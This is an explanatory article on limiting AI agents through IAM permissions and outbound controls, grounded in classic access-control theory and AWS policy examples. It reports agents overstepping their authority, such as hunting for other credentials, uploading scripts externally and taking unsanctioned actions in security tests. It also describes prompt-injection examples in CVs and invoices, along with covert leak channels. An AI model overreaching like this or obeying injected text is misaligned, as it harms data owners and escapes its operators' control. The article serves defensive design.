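# Least-privilege identity permissions and outbound controls for AI agents

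## Agents, permissions and outbound channels

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or sending requests. It needs some power over real systems to be useful, and two kinds of control limit that power. Identity and access management (IAM) determines whether an identified caller may perform an action on a resource, such as reading a file or deleting a database table. Outbound controls restrict whom the agent may contact and what it may send. Administrators configure the two separately, and an agent that is tightly limited under one can be almost unlimited under the other.

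One example is an agent that reconciles invoices by checking each supplier's bill against what the company ordered and paid. It runs on a cloud provider's machines. It reads invoices from one storage bucket (a named container for files), writes its findings to one results table, fetches web pages to look up information such as exchange rates, and can send mail to ask about a discrepancy. It never needs to delete anything. A finance clerk starts it every evening.

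### How an agent acts

The model inside this agent cannot open a bucket or send a message. It produces text, and other software does the rest. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, puts it. The work happens in a loop:

1. The developer's software sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it takes.
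2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs: read a file, for instance, and which file.
3. The software runs the operation, using whatever credential it holds.
4. The software sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far.
5. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

Engineers call the software that runs this loop the harness. Between the second step and the third, the action is only a proposal, and ordinary code can still refuse it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) organizes its review of the field around that moment. Its definition of a tool invocation includes any request from a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information, so a read needs an authorization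 decision as much as a deletion does.

Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and web fetch, run on the provider's servers and return only the results. If the invoice agent fetches a page with web fetch, the request leaves from Anthropic's network and does not pass through the company's firewall.

### What IAM decides

In the third step of the loop, the software contacts a service and has to establish who is making the request. Suppose the invoice agent runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *How IAM works* provides most of the terms for describing such a request. The principal is the identity under which the software makes the request, such as a user, role or agent. The action is the operation requested, such as viewing, creating, editing or deleting. The resource is what the action applies to, such as a bucket or a table. A credential is the password, key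 or token that proves the principal's identity. A policy is a document, attached to an identity or a resource, that defines permissions.

AWS IAM first authenticates a request by matching its credential to a principal, then authorises it by checking the policies. A valid credential is enough only for the first step. Apart from the account's root user, a principal can do only what a policy explicitly allows.

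The invoice agent's principal is an execution role, the IAM identity whose temporary credentials an agent's code uses while it runs. The role's policy allows only reading from the invoice bucket and writing to the results table. This policy follows least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Writing to the results table is the only resource write the role permits, where a resource write is an action that creates, changes or deletes something the IAM system governs.

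IAM checks the role, but not the clerk who asked for the work or the model that chose the action. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user, the model, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request can all be separate parties. If the role can read the directors' expense invoices and the clerk cannot, the clerk may be able to get them by asking the agent. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that lends its own authority to someone who lacks it.

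### What outbound controls decide

An outbound channel is any path by which an agent can pass information to a system or person outside its environment. Mail is the obvious one. Fetching a web page is another, although it looks like reading, because the remote server receives the address the agent asked for and the agent composed that address. Even the lookup that turns a domain name into a numeric address can carry data out. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* warns that lookups through its standard service bypass the firewall that inspects other outgoing traffic. (Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of the environment that holds it.)

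A network filter allows or blocks traffic by address, port or domain name without reading the request. Administrators often give it an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused. An application-layer outbound control, which runs in a tool, gateway or proxy, reads an outgoing request and checks its destination, method, recipient or content. With only a network filter, the company could let the invoice agent reach only the mail server, but the agent could still email anyone. A check inside the mail tool could limit the agent to addresses in the supplier file.

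*The Agent Access Model*, by Silverlock at the network company Cloudflare, compares what application-layer and network controls can observe. The application-layer check, in the harness, can tell a read from an update and constrain a tool's inputs, but it covers only requests that pass through it. The network usually reveals only the destination and some technical attributes of the connection, but it also carries traffic that no tool handled, such as a connection opened by a script that the agent wrote and ran. Silverlock recommends using both and making them fail independently, so that the network rule still applies if the harness has a bug.

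### Deleting an invoice and posting one

Suppose the invoice agent tries two things it should not do, starting with deleting an invoice. The harness sends the request to the storage service with the role's credential attached, and AWS checks whether any policy allows this principal to delete that file. None does, so AWS denies the request.

Next the agent posts the text of the same invoice to an outside website. It first reads the file, which IAM allows because reading invoices is the agent's job, and the text enters the model's context. The agent then calls its web tool, and the harness connects to the site and sends the text. This last request names no AWS resource, needs no AWS credential and goes to a server that may be outside AWS, so IAM never receives it and can't block it.

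Removing the one write permission from the agent's role would not stop the post. Removing the read permission would stop it, but the agent could then no longer do the reconciliation. To block the post and keep the reconciliation, the company would need an outbound control.

Cloud providers make the same distinction in their own terms. AWS distinguishes network paths out of a customer's environment from paths through AWS's own service interfaces, and assigns different controls to each. Databricks, which sells data platforms, tells customers in *Data exfiltration protection* that they need both network controls to close unauthorised paths and access controls to govern what authorised users do with data they can legitimately reach.

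Administrators also set an agent's permissions and network access separately. In AWS's command for creating an agent on its managed agent service, the role and the network mode are separate settings. In AWS's configuration library, the network mode defaults to public, with internet access. Functions on Lambda, an AWS service that runs short programs on demand, also have internet access by default, according to AWS's *Enable internet access for VPC-connected Lambda functions*. An administrator who writes a faultless role but leaves the network setting unchanged can therefore end up with an agent that can't delete invoices but can send all of them anywhere on the internet. Silverlock notes that an agent with a database connection and an open outbound path can read a table and post it elsewhere before alarms tuned to human speed have finished sampling.

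A network filter, in turn, cannot distinguish reading an invoice from deleting one, because both are encrypted requests to the same storage service. If the filter lets the agent reach that service, it allows both requests, and only IAM can distinguish them.

IAM can control some of what leaves the company, depending on which service handles the request. If the agent's mail tool uses Amazon's mail service, sending a message is an IAM action, and an AWS policy can restrict the recipients, including those copied and blind-copied. These conditions apply only to addresses, not the text of the message, so a permitted recipient can still receive the wrong invoice. If the tool uses the company's own mail server, AWS policies don't apply to sending. Copying an invoice into a stranger's AWS bucket is also an outbound transfer, and AWS customers can restrict it with a perimeter policy, a cloud rule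 that permits access only between trusted identities, trusted resources and expected networks. None of these policies covers the website in the example.

### Why an agent would do either

Sometimes the agent is mistaken. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety check for the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to cancel a job. The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. An invoice agent could similarly confuse two suppliers and mail one the other's balance.

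An agent can also understand its task but exceed its authority in pursuing it. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking. Another tried to upload a script to an outside sharing service to get help with debugging. The invoice agent might upload a scan it cannot read to a free conversion site, simply to complete its task, without any attacker involved. Agents have done much worse in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* found that agents trying to solve a security exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, with internet access deliberately open and the sandbox intact.

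These two causes can overlap. Anthropic attributes an agent's deletion of some remote code branches to overeagerness, though it began with a misread instruction. The company also lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, as a separate threat, but said it did not currently see this in practice. For access control, that case belongs with overreach because the agent is again doing something nobody authorised. Such lists began to include overreach fairly recently. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written in January 2025 for an early web-browsing agent, named harmful tasks set by users, model mistakes and prompt injections as the agent's specific risks.

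Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text and wrongly follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction. Invoices carry the same risk because outsiders write them.

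The comparison in that title shows why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, the database executes input as a command when it should treat it as data. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model lacks this separation and predicts the next token (a word or piece of one) from all the text so far, whether it came from the developer or a supplier. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

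Models have nonetheless become much harder to fool. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted hostile instructions in files, settings and program output that agents met during 40 realistic tasks. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average is a poor guide to current systems because the 19 include GPT-3.5-Turbo and several small open models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a different test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. A company processing a few hundred invoices may never meet an attack that works, but a low failure rate is less reassuring for attacks than for honest mistakes, because an attacker chooses the wording and can keep sending invoices.

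Prompt instructions alone do not reliably stop an agent from taking harmful actions. In defence tests by Nguyen and colleagues, stricter instructions sharply reduced the attack success rate, from 58.2% to 14.3%, but some attacks still succeeded. IAM and outbound controls apply to the request itself, regardless of what prompted it. They can block a deletion whether the agent was confused, hijacked or overzealous, and Anthropic gives blocking the action as the defence for every cause on its list.

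Deciding how much to block is harder. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The invoice agent processes text written by suppliers, and a supplier should not be able to read other suppliers' bills, write to the results table or send mail in the company's name. A strict reading of the rule would therefore remove nearly all the permissions the agent needs. A company that wants one agent to do the whole job has to let it read untrusted text while it holds private data, and then control what it can send out.

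## What access-control theory says about limiting writes and messages

In the early 1970s, computer scientists studied how to let a program read private data while controlling what it could send out. Customers at the time shared large machines and ran other people's software on their own files. The research shows why restricting permissions can leave communication unrestricted, and vice versa.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

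*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, including the classic statement of least privilege. The principle applies to every program and every user, and it is mainly meant to limit damage. A program with few privileges can do little harm by accident, and when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit.

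Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be suspicious of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the caller's authority may have changed since. AWS follows this principle when it checks each of the invoice agent's storage requests.

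Both principles concern access to stored objects, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on access alone gives a dangerously narrow view of security. They distinguished the unauthorised release of information from its modification, since an intruder can alter a file without seeing its contents. They also described a more ambitious kind of control, "putting strings on information", which restricts what a recipient does with data after receiving it. For instance, a tax adviser needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems attempted this in 1975, and those that did had incomplete mechanisms.

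The invoice agent is in the same position as the adviser. Least privilege lets it read the invoices because its job requires that, but does not determine where the contents may go.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had already isolated that second question. When a customer runs someone else's program on private data, the program can produce wrong results or leak the data to the program's owner, even if the system prevents all unauthorised access. Unlike wrong results, a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to constrain the program so that it cannot leak the data.

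The paper describes some obvious ways for the program to leak data to its owner, such as writing to a file in the owner's directory or sending the owner a message. The program can also hide data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. Another method requires no write permission. Some systems prevent anyone from opening a file for writing while another program is reading it. On those systems, a program with read-only access can encode data by opening and closing a file in a pattern its owner can observe.

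Lampson sorted the routes into three categories:

- **Storage channels** are places where the confined program can leave information for an outsider to read.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the job requires, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels** are features of the system that nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the machine's speed.

Suitable coding will get information through even a noisy and very slow covert channel, as long as the effect is not zero. Saltzer and Schroeder called such signalling "banging on the walls", a phrase they credited to D. Edwards. In an even simpler example of theirs, a program just stops, and its puzzled user reveals this by asking the program's author for help. They thought complete confinement on a shared system was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

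Lampson proposed rules for confining a program so that it can't leak its customer's data. Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would be sufficient but is impractical. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets it call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined. A further rule, masking, requires the customer, not the program, to determine everything that goes into legitimate and covert channels. Industrial purchasing already handles bills this way. The customer computes the price from published terms, and the vendor can refuse the order. Where masking a covert channel would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

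These rules apply fairly directly to the invoice agent. Its mail to suppliers is a legitimate channel, and a free-text message can hold a whole ledger. If the company replaced free text with eight fixed enquiries, the choice of enquiry would carry at most three bits per message (2³ = 8), plus whatever the timing and choice of recipient reveal. Transitivity applies to the agent's tools, since confining the agent achieves little if it can pass data to an unconfined web-fetching service.

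### From permission lists to information flow

A permission list records which programs may open which files. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning pointed out that most access-control mechanisms govern immediate access and ignore the paths information can take when permissions are combined. If a program can read file A and write to file B, people who can read B may learn what is in A, even though no entry in the list gives them access to A.

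The US military had an interest in closing such paths. The research organisation MITRE developed the Bell–LaPadula model for the Air Force. The model assigns a security level to every subject (a program acting for a user) and every object. One rule stops subjects from reading above their level. Another, the *-property (pronounced "star property"), stops them from passing information to a lower level. The original *-property requires that, if a subject can read one object and write to another at the same time, the second object's level is at least as high as the first's.

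Bell (1974) argues in *Secure Computer Systems* that a subject with read access to secret material and write access to an unclassified file might copy the secret into that file. The system would still list the file as unclassified, so it would no longer control who could read the secret. It must therefore refuse the combination in advance, without waiting to see whether the subject copies anything.

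Removing an agent's write permissions is not enough to enforce the *-property, which limits writes in a broader sense. Bell counted line printers and teletypewriters as objects alongside files, so printing a page was a write. A resource write is much narrower and does not include posting to an outside website. A company can therefore remove all of an agent's resource writes and still leave it able to post to such a site, which the 1974 model would treat as writing to the lowest level.

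Denning generalised the military levels into a model with three main parts:

- a finite set of security classes;
- a flow relation, in which A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B;
- a combining operator, ⊕, in which anything computed from inputs of classes A and B belongs to class A ⊕ B.

Under a few modest assumptions, these parts form a lattice, which is a partially ordered set in which any two classes A and B have a least upper bound. This bound, written A ⊕ B, is the lowest class that both may flow into. A process of class P may read from class A only if A → P, and write to class B only if P → B. Any flow from A to B through the process must therefore satisfy A → P → B, which implies A → B.

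Classes can be sets as well as military ranks. For the invoice agent, an item's class could be the set of suppliers whose private information it contains. Information may flow from one class to another if the second includes every supplier in the first, and combining two items produces the union of their sets. If the agent has read invoices from two suppliers, Acme and Birch, its class is {Acme, Birch}. Acme's mailbox has the class {Acme}, which does not include Birch, so the system refuses any mail from the agent to Acme.

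The rule also blocks a harmless question about Acme's own bill, because it depends on what the agent has read and not on what the message contains. A company could start a fresh run for each supplier, so that no run holds both suppliers' information, or it could allow exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted human judgement before a system released information to a lower class. Bell exempted "trusted subjects" from the *-property, but only after someone had demonstrated that they would not mix levels.

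Information can also flow when a program does not act. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero. If *b* starts out nonzero, its final value reveals whether *a* was zero, even when the program leaves *b* unchanged. Similarly, if the invoice agent writes to suppliers only about discrepancies, a supplier that receives no mail learns that the company found none.

Denning concluded that a practical system needs both access control and flow control. The write rule in Denning's flow model keeps secrets from leaking to lower classes, but it lets a process modify objects in a higher class than its own, so it does not protect those objects from damage. The model also omits covert channels, such as system load, and some ordinary permissions, including the right to execute code.

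### The confused deputy

Permissions can also fail when the system performs every check it should. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a story it calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had authority to write there, and the debugging output destroyed the billing information.

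A narrower permission would have prevented this particular loss, since the compiler needed to write only one file in the directory. Hardy's broader diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

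Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to send all outstanding bills to a new address. If the agent complied, it would use the company's authority to read the bills and mail them to an address the supplier provided. This is the same fault as at Tymshare, although it would release data instead of overwriting it. Following the capability approach, the mail tool could accept a reference to the invoice under review and look up the supplier's address itself. Text in the invoice could still influence the wording of the mail, but it could no longer determine the recipient.

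### Why neither layer implies the other

An IAM policy can be written as a function:

*f*(principal, action, resource, context) = allow or deny

The context holds facts such as the time and the network the request came from. A service that uses the policy evaluates *f* for each request and performs the action only if the answer is "allow". A real policy may contain hundreds of statements, but together they give one answer per request.

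The case of the invoice posted to an outside website can now be put in general terms. Let *R* be a resource that the agent may read, and let *D* be the outside destination. Assume that the agent has a working channel to *D*, and that neither the channel nor *D* submits requests to *f*. A leak then takes three steps:

1. The agent asks to read *R*. The storage service evaluates *f*, gets "allow" and returns the text, which enters the model's context.
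2. The model composes a message containing the text. This is computation inside the model, and nothing evaluates *f*.
3. The harness sends the message to *D*, which accepts it under its own rules. Again, nothing evaluates *f*.

Steps 2 and 3 do not depend on the value of *f*, so they hold for any policy that allows the read, even the strictest one, which allows the agent to read *R* and denies it everything else. Changing *f* can block the flow from *R* to *D* only by denying the read. The remaining remedy is to withhold the channel, which is a change to the agent's environment.

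A rule that denies read access to *R* must also cover copies of *R*. If the results table contains a summary of *R*, an agent that can read the table can leak the summary.

The converse needs a second function, *g*, for the outbound control. It takes a message's destination and returns "pass" or "block". Suppose *g* blocks every destination except the storage service, which the agent must reach to read *R*, and that, through an oversight, *f* allows the agent to delete *R*. If the agent sends a deletion request to the storage service, *g* passes it, *f* allows it, and the service deletes *R*. Blocking more websites would not help, because nothing leaves the company. If *R* were a file on the agent's own disk, the deletion would not cross the network, so even a *g* that blocked every destination could not prevent it.

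A company can therefore block the leak, the deletion, both, or neither, so a strict control on one is no evidence of how strict the other is.

### Where the argument stops

The first half of the derivation assumes that sending never involves *f*. That is false when sending is itself an authorised cloud action, as with mail sent through a cloud provider's own service. Permissions have long applied to more than files. Saltzer and Schroeder's table of protected objects includes message queues, with a separate permission for adding a message, and input and output devices, with a separate permission for writing to them.

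Copying an invoice into a stranger's bucket is also a resource write, so removing the write permission prevents that leak. All but two of Lampson's examples used storage of some kind, so access control is useful against leaks.

Even when a service does evaluate *f* before sending, a policy that checks only the recipient cannot keep Birch's balance out of a message to Acme. A company could add to the context a record of what the agent has read, and *f* would then enforce a flow rule, making access control harder to distinguish from flow control. An early system called ADEPT did something similar, labelling each output file with the highest classification the program had encountered. Such rules are easy to get wrong. Denning noticed that ADEPT, as its designer described it, still let a process with top-secret clearance write into an existing file of a lower class.

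The converse has exceptions too. A proxy that inspects each request and refuses deletions protects *R*, although it is then making an authorisation decision elsewhere in the system. Cutting off the agent's access to the storage service also protects *R*, but it prevents the agent from reading *R*.

The derivation shows what an agent could leak but doesn't estimate how often it will. It does indicate that read permissions matter most for leaks, because an agent that can read only one supplier's invoices can leak only those invoices, whatever else it may write or delete. An administrator worried about exfiltration should usually cut read permissions before write permissions, even though write permissions tend to look more dangerous.

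### The principles in standards and in work on agents

The US government's catalogue of security controls has separate controls for least privilege, information flow and boundary protection. The catalogue is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and engineers usually call it SP 800-53. According to the text reproduced in Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, AC-6 requires least privilege, and AC-4 requires an organisation to enforce approved authorisations for the flow of information within a system and between connected systems. Boundary protection, SC-7, belongs to a different family and covers communications at the system's edges. A minor release in August 2025 did not change the requirements of any of the three.

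STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* includes the official discussion of AC-4, which lists ways to enforce flow rules. One is to prohibit transfers between connected systems while still allowing access, which is the same restriction as in the tax adviser example. Others include packet filters at the boundary and checks of write permissions. Both IAM and network controls can therefore help meet AC-4, but giving an agent a role that satisfies AC-6 is not enough to meet it.

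Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) make a similar separation for agents in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. They examine 11 attacks on agent products and treat least privilege, complete mediation and secure information flow as different principles that an attack may violate. They also explain why these principles are harder to apply to agents. A developer can work out a conventional app's permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's purpose depends on what the user asks it to do.

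Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Least privilege would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and the system has to determine them when the agent's context already contains text from strangers. Clearing the context first would be safe but would discard what the agent had learned. The example also shows that writes and messages can't be neatly separated, because posting the comment both changes a record and communicates with everyone who can read it.

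Complete mediation requires checking actions at a suitable point. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily separate reading from posting. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests the clicks produce. They are sceptical of using a language model to decide which requests to allow. A model that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%, which an attacker can exploit, and nobody can prove that it will always enforce a policy. By Bell's standard, such a model would not qualify as a trusted subject.

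Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, turn the principles into a design called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and a new temporary agent carries out each task. A data minimiser limits what the temporary agent receives, and an I/O firewall checks its messages to and from outside services. The minimiser's policy changes based on completed tasks, but the firewall's rules stay fixed, so a mistake in the minimiser's policy need not weaken the checks on outbound messages.

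Discarding the agent after each task is similar to Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls. It would also help with Acme and Birch if the company handled each supplier in a separate task. However, the minimiser would have to identify correctly what each task needs, and the firewall would still have to check the text of any mail.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, describes newer flow controls as tracking how untrusted data spreads. These controls often work in the opposite direction from the military models of the 1970s, following outside text into the agent's decisions rather than secrets on their way out. The invoice agent needs both kinds of tracking, because a supplier's text should not determine who receives mail and Birch's balance should not reach Acme.

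Denning preferred to check a program's information flows before it ran, partly because refusals during a run can leak information. A program can trigger a chosen number of violations, which its owner can then count in the log. But checking in advance requires a finished program, and an ordinary agent has none because it picks each action after seeing the result of the last. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two recent designs, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes code to carry out the task, so that conventional analysis can trace where the data would go.

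## How identity policies limit what an agent can change

An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so an administrator cannot list them beforehand but can decide which ones the cloud provider will carry out. In its guidance on giving agents access to cloud resources, AWS tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it holds. A reviewer can find every call an ordinary program makes by reading its source code, but an agent's source code shows only which tools it has. AWS therefore recommends choosing permissions based on both what the task needs and how much damage the company could accept if the agent misused them.

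### A policy for the invoice agent

An administrator could attach this policy to the invoice agent's execution role:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadInvoices",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject"],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
      ]
    },
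    {
      "Sid": "WriteFindings",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:PutItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/findings"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "Version" line gives the edition of AWS's policy language, not the date of the policy. "Statement" contains the list of rules. Each rule has a "Sid", which is only a label for human readers, and an "Effect", which is either "Allow" or "Deny".

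In the first rule, the "Action" line covers listing the files in a bucket and reading a file in S3, AWS's storage service. The "Resource" line gives the targets as ARNs (Amazon Resource Names), the identifiers AWS uses for everything in an account. It has two ARNs because listing applies to the bucket and reading applies to the files inside it. The asterisk stands for every file.

The second rule allows only one operation, adding an entry to one table in DynamoDB, an AWS database service. The table's ARN specifies the region, account number and table.

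AWS denies any action unless a policy allows it, so under this policy the agent can't delete an invoice or upload an altered one. It can't delete the results table or write to any other table, such as one holding suppliers' bank details. It can't change the bucket's access rules to let outsiders in. It also can't attach a new policy to its role or create a second role, because those are IAM actions and the policy allows none.

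The agent can still make some harmful writes. DynamoDB's add operation replaces any existing entry with the same key, so the agent can overwrite last night's findings even though it can't delete them. It can also record a wrong finding, because IAM checks which table the agent writes to but not whether the figures are right.

The same is true of uploading to S3. *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an AWS guide to its service for running agents, gives an example of properly scoped permissions that allows both reading and uploading files in one bucket. With those permissions on the invoice bucket, the agent could replace an invoice by uploading a different file with the same name. The company could recover the original only if it had set S3 to keep old versions.

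Administrators can use AWS's IAM Access Analyzer to draft such policies from the logs of what a role has done. The draft doesn't cover individual file reads in S3, and it often has placeholders where the names of particular buckets and tables belong, so the administrator still has to decide which ones the role may use.

### How AWS reaches a decision

Suppose the agent asks to add a finding to the results table. AWS (2025) describes the order in which its software checks such a request:

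1. It looks through every policy that applies for a "Deny" statement matching the request. A single match, called an explicit deny, ends the process with a refusal.
2. It checks any resource control policies, which are organisation-wide limits on what anyone may do to resources in the company's accounts.
3. It checks any service control policies, which are organisation-wide limits on what principals in those accounts may do.
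4. It checks whether the resource has a policy of its own. The results table has none.
5. It checks the identity policy, the one attached to the role. The "WriteFindings" rule matches, so the check continues.
6. It checks the permissions boundary, if the role has one. This is a second policy that sets the most the role can ever be allowed.
7. It checks the session policy, if the software that obtained the role's temporary credentials supplied one. This is a further limit that lasts as long as those credentials.

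AWS then allows the write. A request to delete an invoice would pass the first four checks but fail the fifth because no rule matches, which AWS calls an implicit deny.

For a resource without a policy of its own, the result is an intersection of sets:

allowed = (identity ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organisation-wide) − explicit denies

Each term is the set of requests that one type of policy allows, and the term for an optional policy is omitted if nobody has set that policy. Only the identity policy grants permissions. The others can only remove them, so a central security team can manage the boundary and leave the identity policy to developers.

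A policy on a resource can directly grant access that an identity's permissions boundary leaves out, but not access that the boundary explicitly denies. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes an employee called Nikhil whose boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention the service that stores passwords and keys. AWS still stops Nikhil from writing to the logs bucket if someone adds a rule to the bucket that allows it, but he can read a stored secret if someone adds a rule to the secret that lets him.

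Roles get somewhat more protection than users. When a resource policy grants access to a role, the permissions boundary and session policy still limit that access. When it grants access to a particular session of the role, the session can use that access even if the boundary or session policy doesn't allow it. Agents work in these sessions, so an administrator who wants to be certain that an agent never touches the payroll bucket should write an explicit deny.

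Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud have similar features under different names. In Azure, administrators assign a role to a principal at a chosen scope, such as one group of resources or a whole subscription. Deny assignments override those grants, and a managed identity serves the same purpose as AWS's execution role. Google Cloud has allow and deny policies, and checks the deny policies first. Programs there run under an identity called a service account. Principal access boundary policies limit which resources a principal can reach, and Credential Access Boundaries narrow the permissions of a temporary token for cloud storage, much as an AWS session policy would.

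### Stopping the role from growing

Although the invoice agent can't widen its own role, people can. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agent identity describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds and grants more access than the fixes need. AWS warns against a similar habit, in which developers add a permission after each "access denied" error without asking why the agent tried to use it.

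A permissions boundary limits the effect of these mistakes. If the invoice agent's boundary allows only the three operations in its policy, the agent still cannot delete files when a developer attaches another policy granting every S3 action. The developer would also have to change the boundary, and the security team can reserve that permission for itself.

Permissions boundaries matter more for agents whose job includes managing permissions, such as one that sets up new applications and creates a role for each. In AWS's example, an administrator lets a colleague create users. The colleague, who cannot access S3, could create a user who can. An agent that can create roles could likewise create a role with more permissions than its own and then use it.

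María's solution has three parts, and it works for roles as well as for users:

- Zhang may create a user only if he attaches a boundary that María has written. When he forgets, AWS refuses the request.
- An explicit deny stops him from removing a boundary.
- Another explicit deny stops him from editing the boundary policy itself. Otherwise he could leave the boundary attached and rewrite its contents.

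An agent under these rules could still create a role with every permission the boundary allows. The agent's own identity policy therefore doesn't show everything it can do, and a reviewer should read the boundary instead.

AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* recommends service control policies for restricting every principal in an account, because one policy covers them all. A role can have only one permissions boundary, of at most 6,144 characters. A company with many agents could use an organisation-wide service control policy to block what no agent should ever do, such as turning off logging, and write a boundary for each type of agent.

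### The four identities behind a request

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a different kind of limit for each identity involved when an agent acts: the agent, the service it runs as, the individual transaction and the user.

| Identity | For the invoice agent | What to attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its entry in the company's directory | A name, an owner and a stated purpose |
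| Service | The execution role | The identity policy and the permissions boundary |
| Transaction | Tonight's run | A session policy and descriptive tags |
| User | The finance clerk who started the run | The clerk's own permissions |

The first row comes from Microsoft, which wants every agent to have a dedicated identity with a named human owner. When several agents share one secret, investigators can't tell which of them acted, and the company running them can't revoke one agent's access without revoking access for all of them.

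The agent's role can read the directors' expense invoices but the clerk cannot, so the clerk could use the agent to see them. Passing along the user's identity addresses this confused-deputy problem. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends that the agent send signed claims about the clerk, so that the service holding the invoices can apply the clerk's permissions too. It advises against having the agent take on the clerk's role, because the agent could then do everything the clerk can, and the logs would no longer show which of them had acted.

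This protection works only if the service can interpret the claims and there is a user for them to describe. If a timer started the agent instead of a clerk, only the role would limit it. AWS's AgentCore guide has a cruder rule that works without claims: the role should have no more privileges than the people who can start the agent. If five people can start it, the role should allow only what all five are allowed to do.

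In December 2026, AWS began previewing a feature that gives each agent its own identity. According to 林's *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (2026), the feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, and checks the running program's characteristics before issuing a credential. Its signed tokens last up to an hour. Its certificates last 12 hours by default, but administrators can shorten this to one hour. The feature makes agents easier to tell apart but does not reduce their permissions. An agent running under a broad role still has all of that role's permissions, as KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out.

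### Temporary credentials and temporary permissions

AWS advises giving agents credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. The harness gets them by "assuming" a role, which means asking AWS's token service for a temporary session under that role. The short lifetime mainly protects against theft, because a credential copied from a log file is useless an hour later.

Short credential lifetimes do much less to restrain the agent itself. AWS notes that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so 15 minutes is ample time to do damage. A harness also normally renews the credential when it expires. The session policy limits what the agent can do while the credential is valid.

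AWS recommends a separate session policy for each tool. In its sample code, an agent assumes a data role with the ReadOnlyAccess policy attached, so the session can't write or delete anything even if the role can. The session can still read almost everything the role can, because ReadOnlyAccess covers reads across most of AWS. A company worried about leaks would benefit more from a policy that limits what the agent can read.

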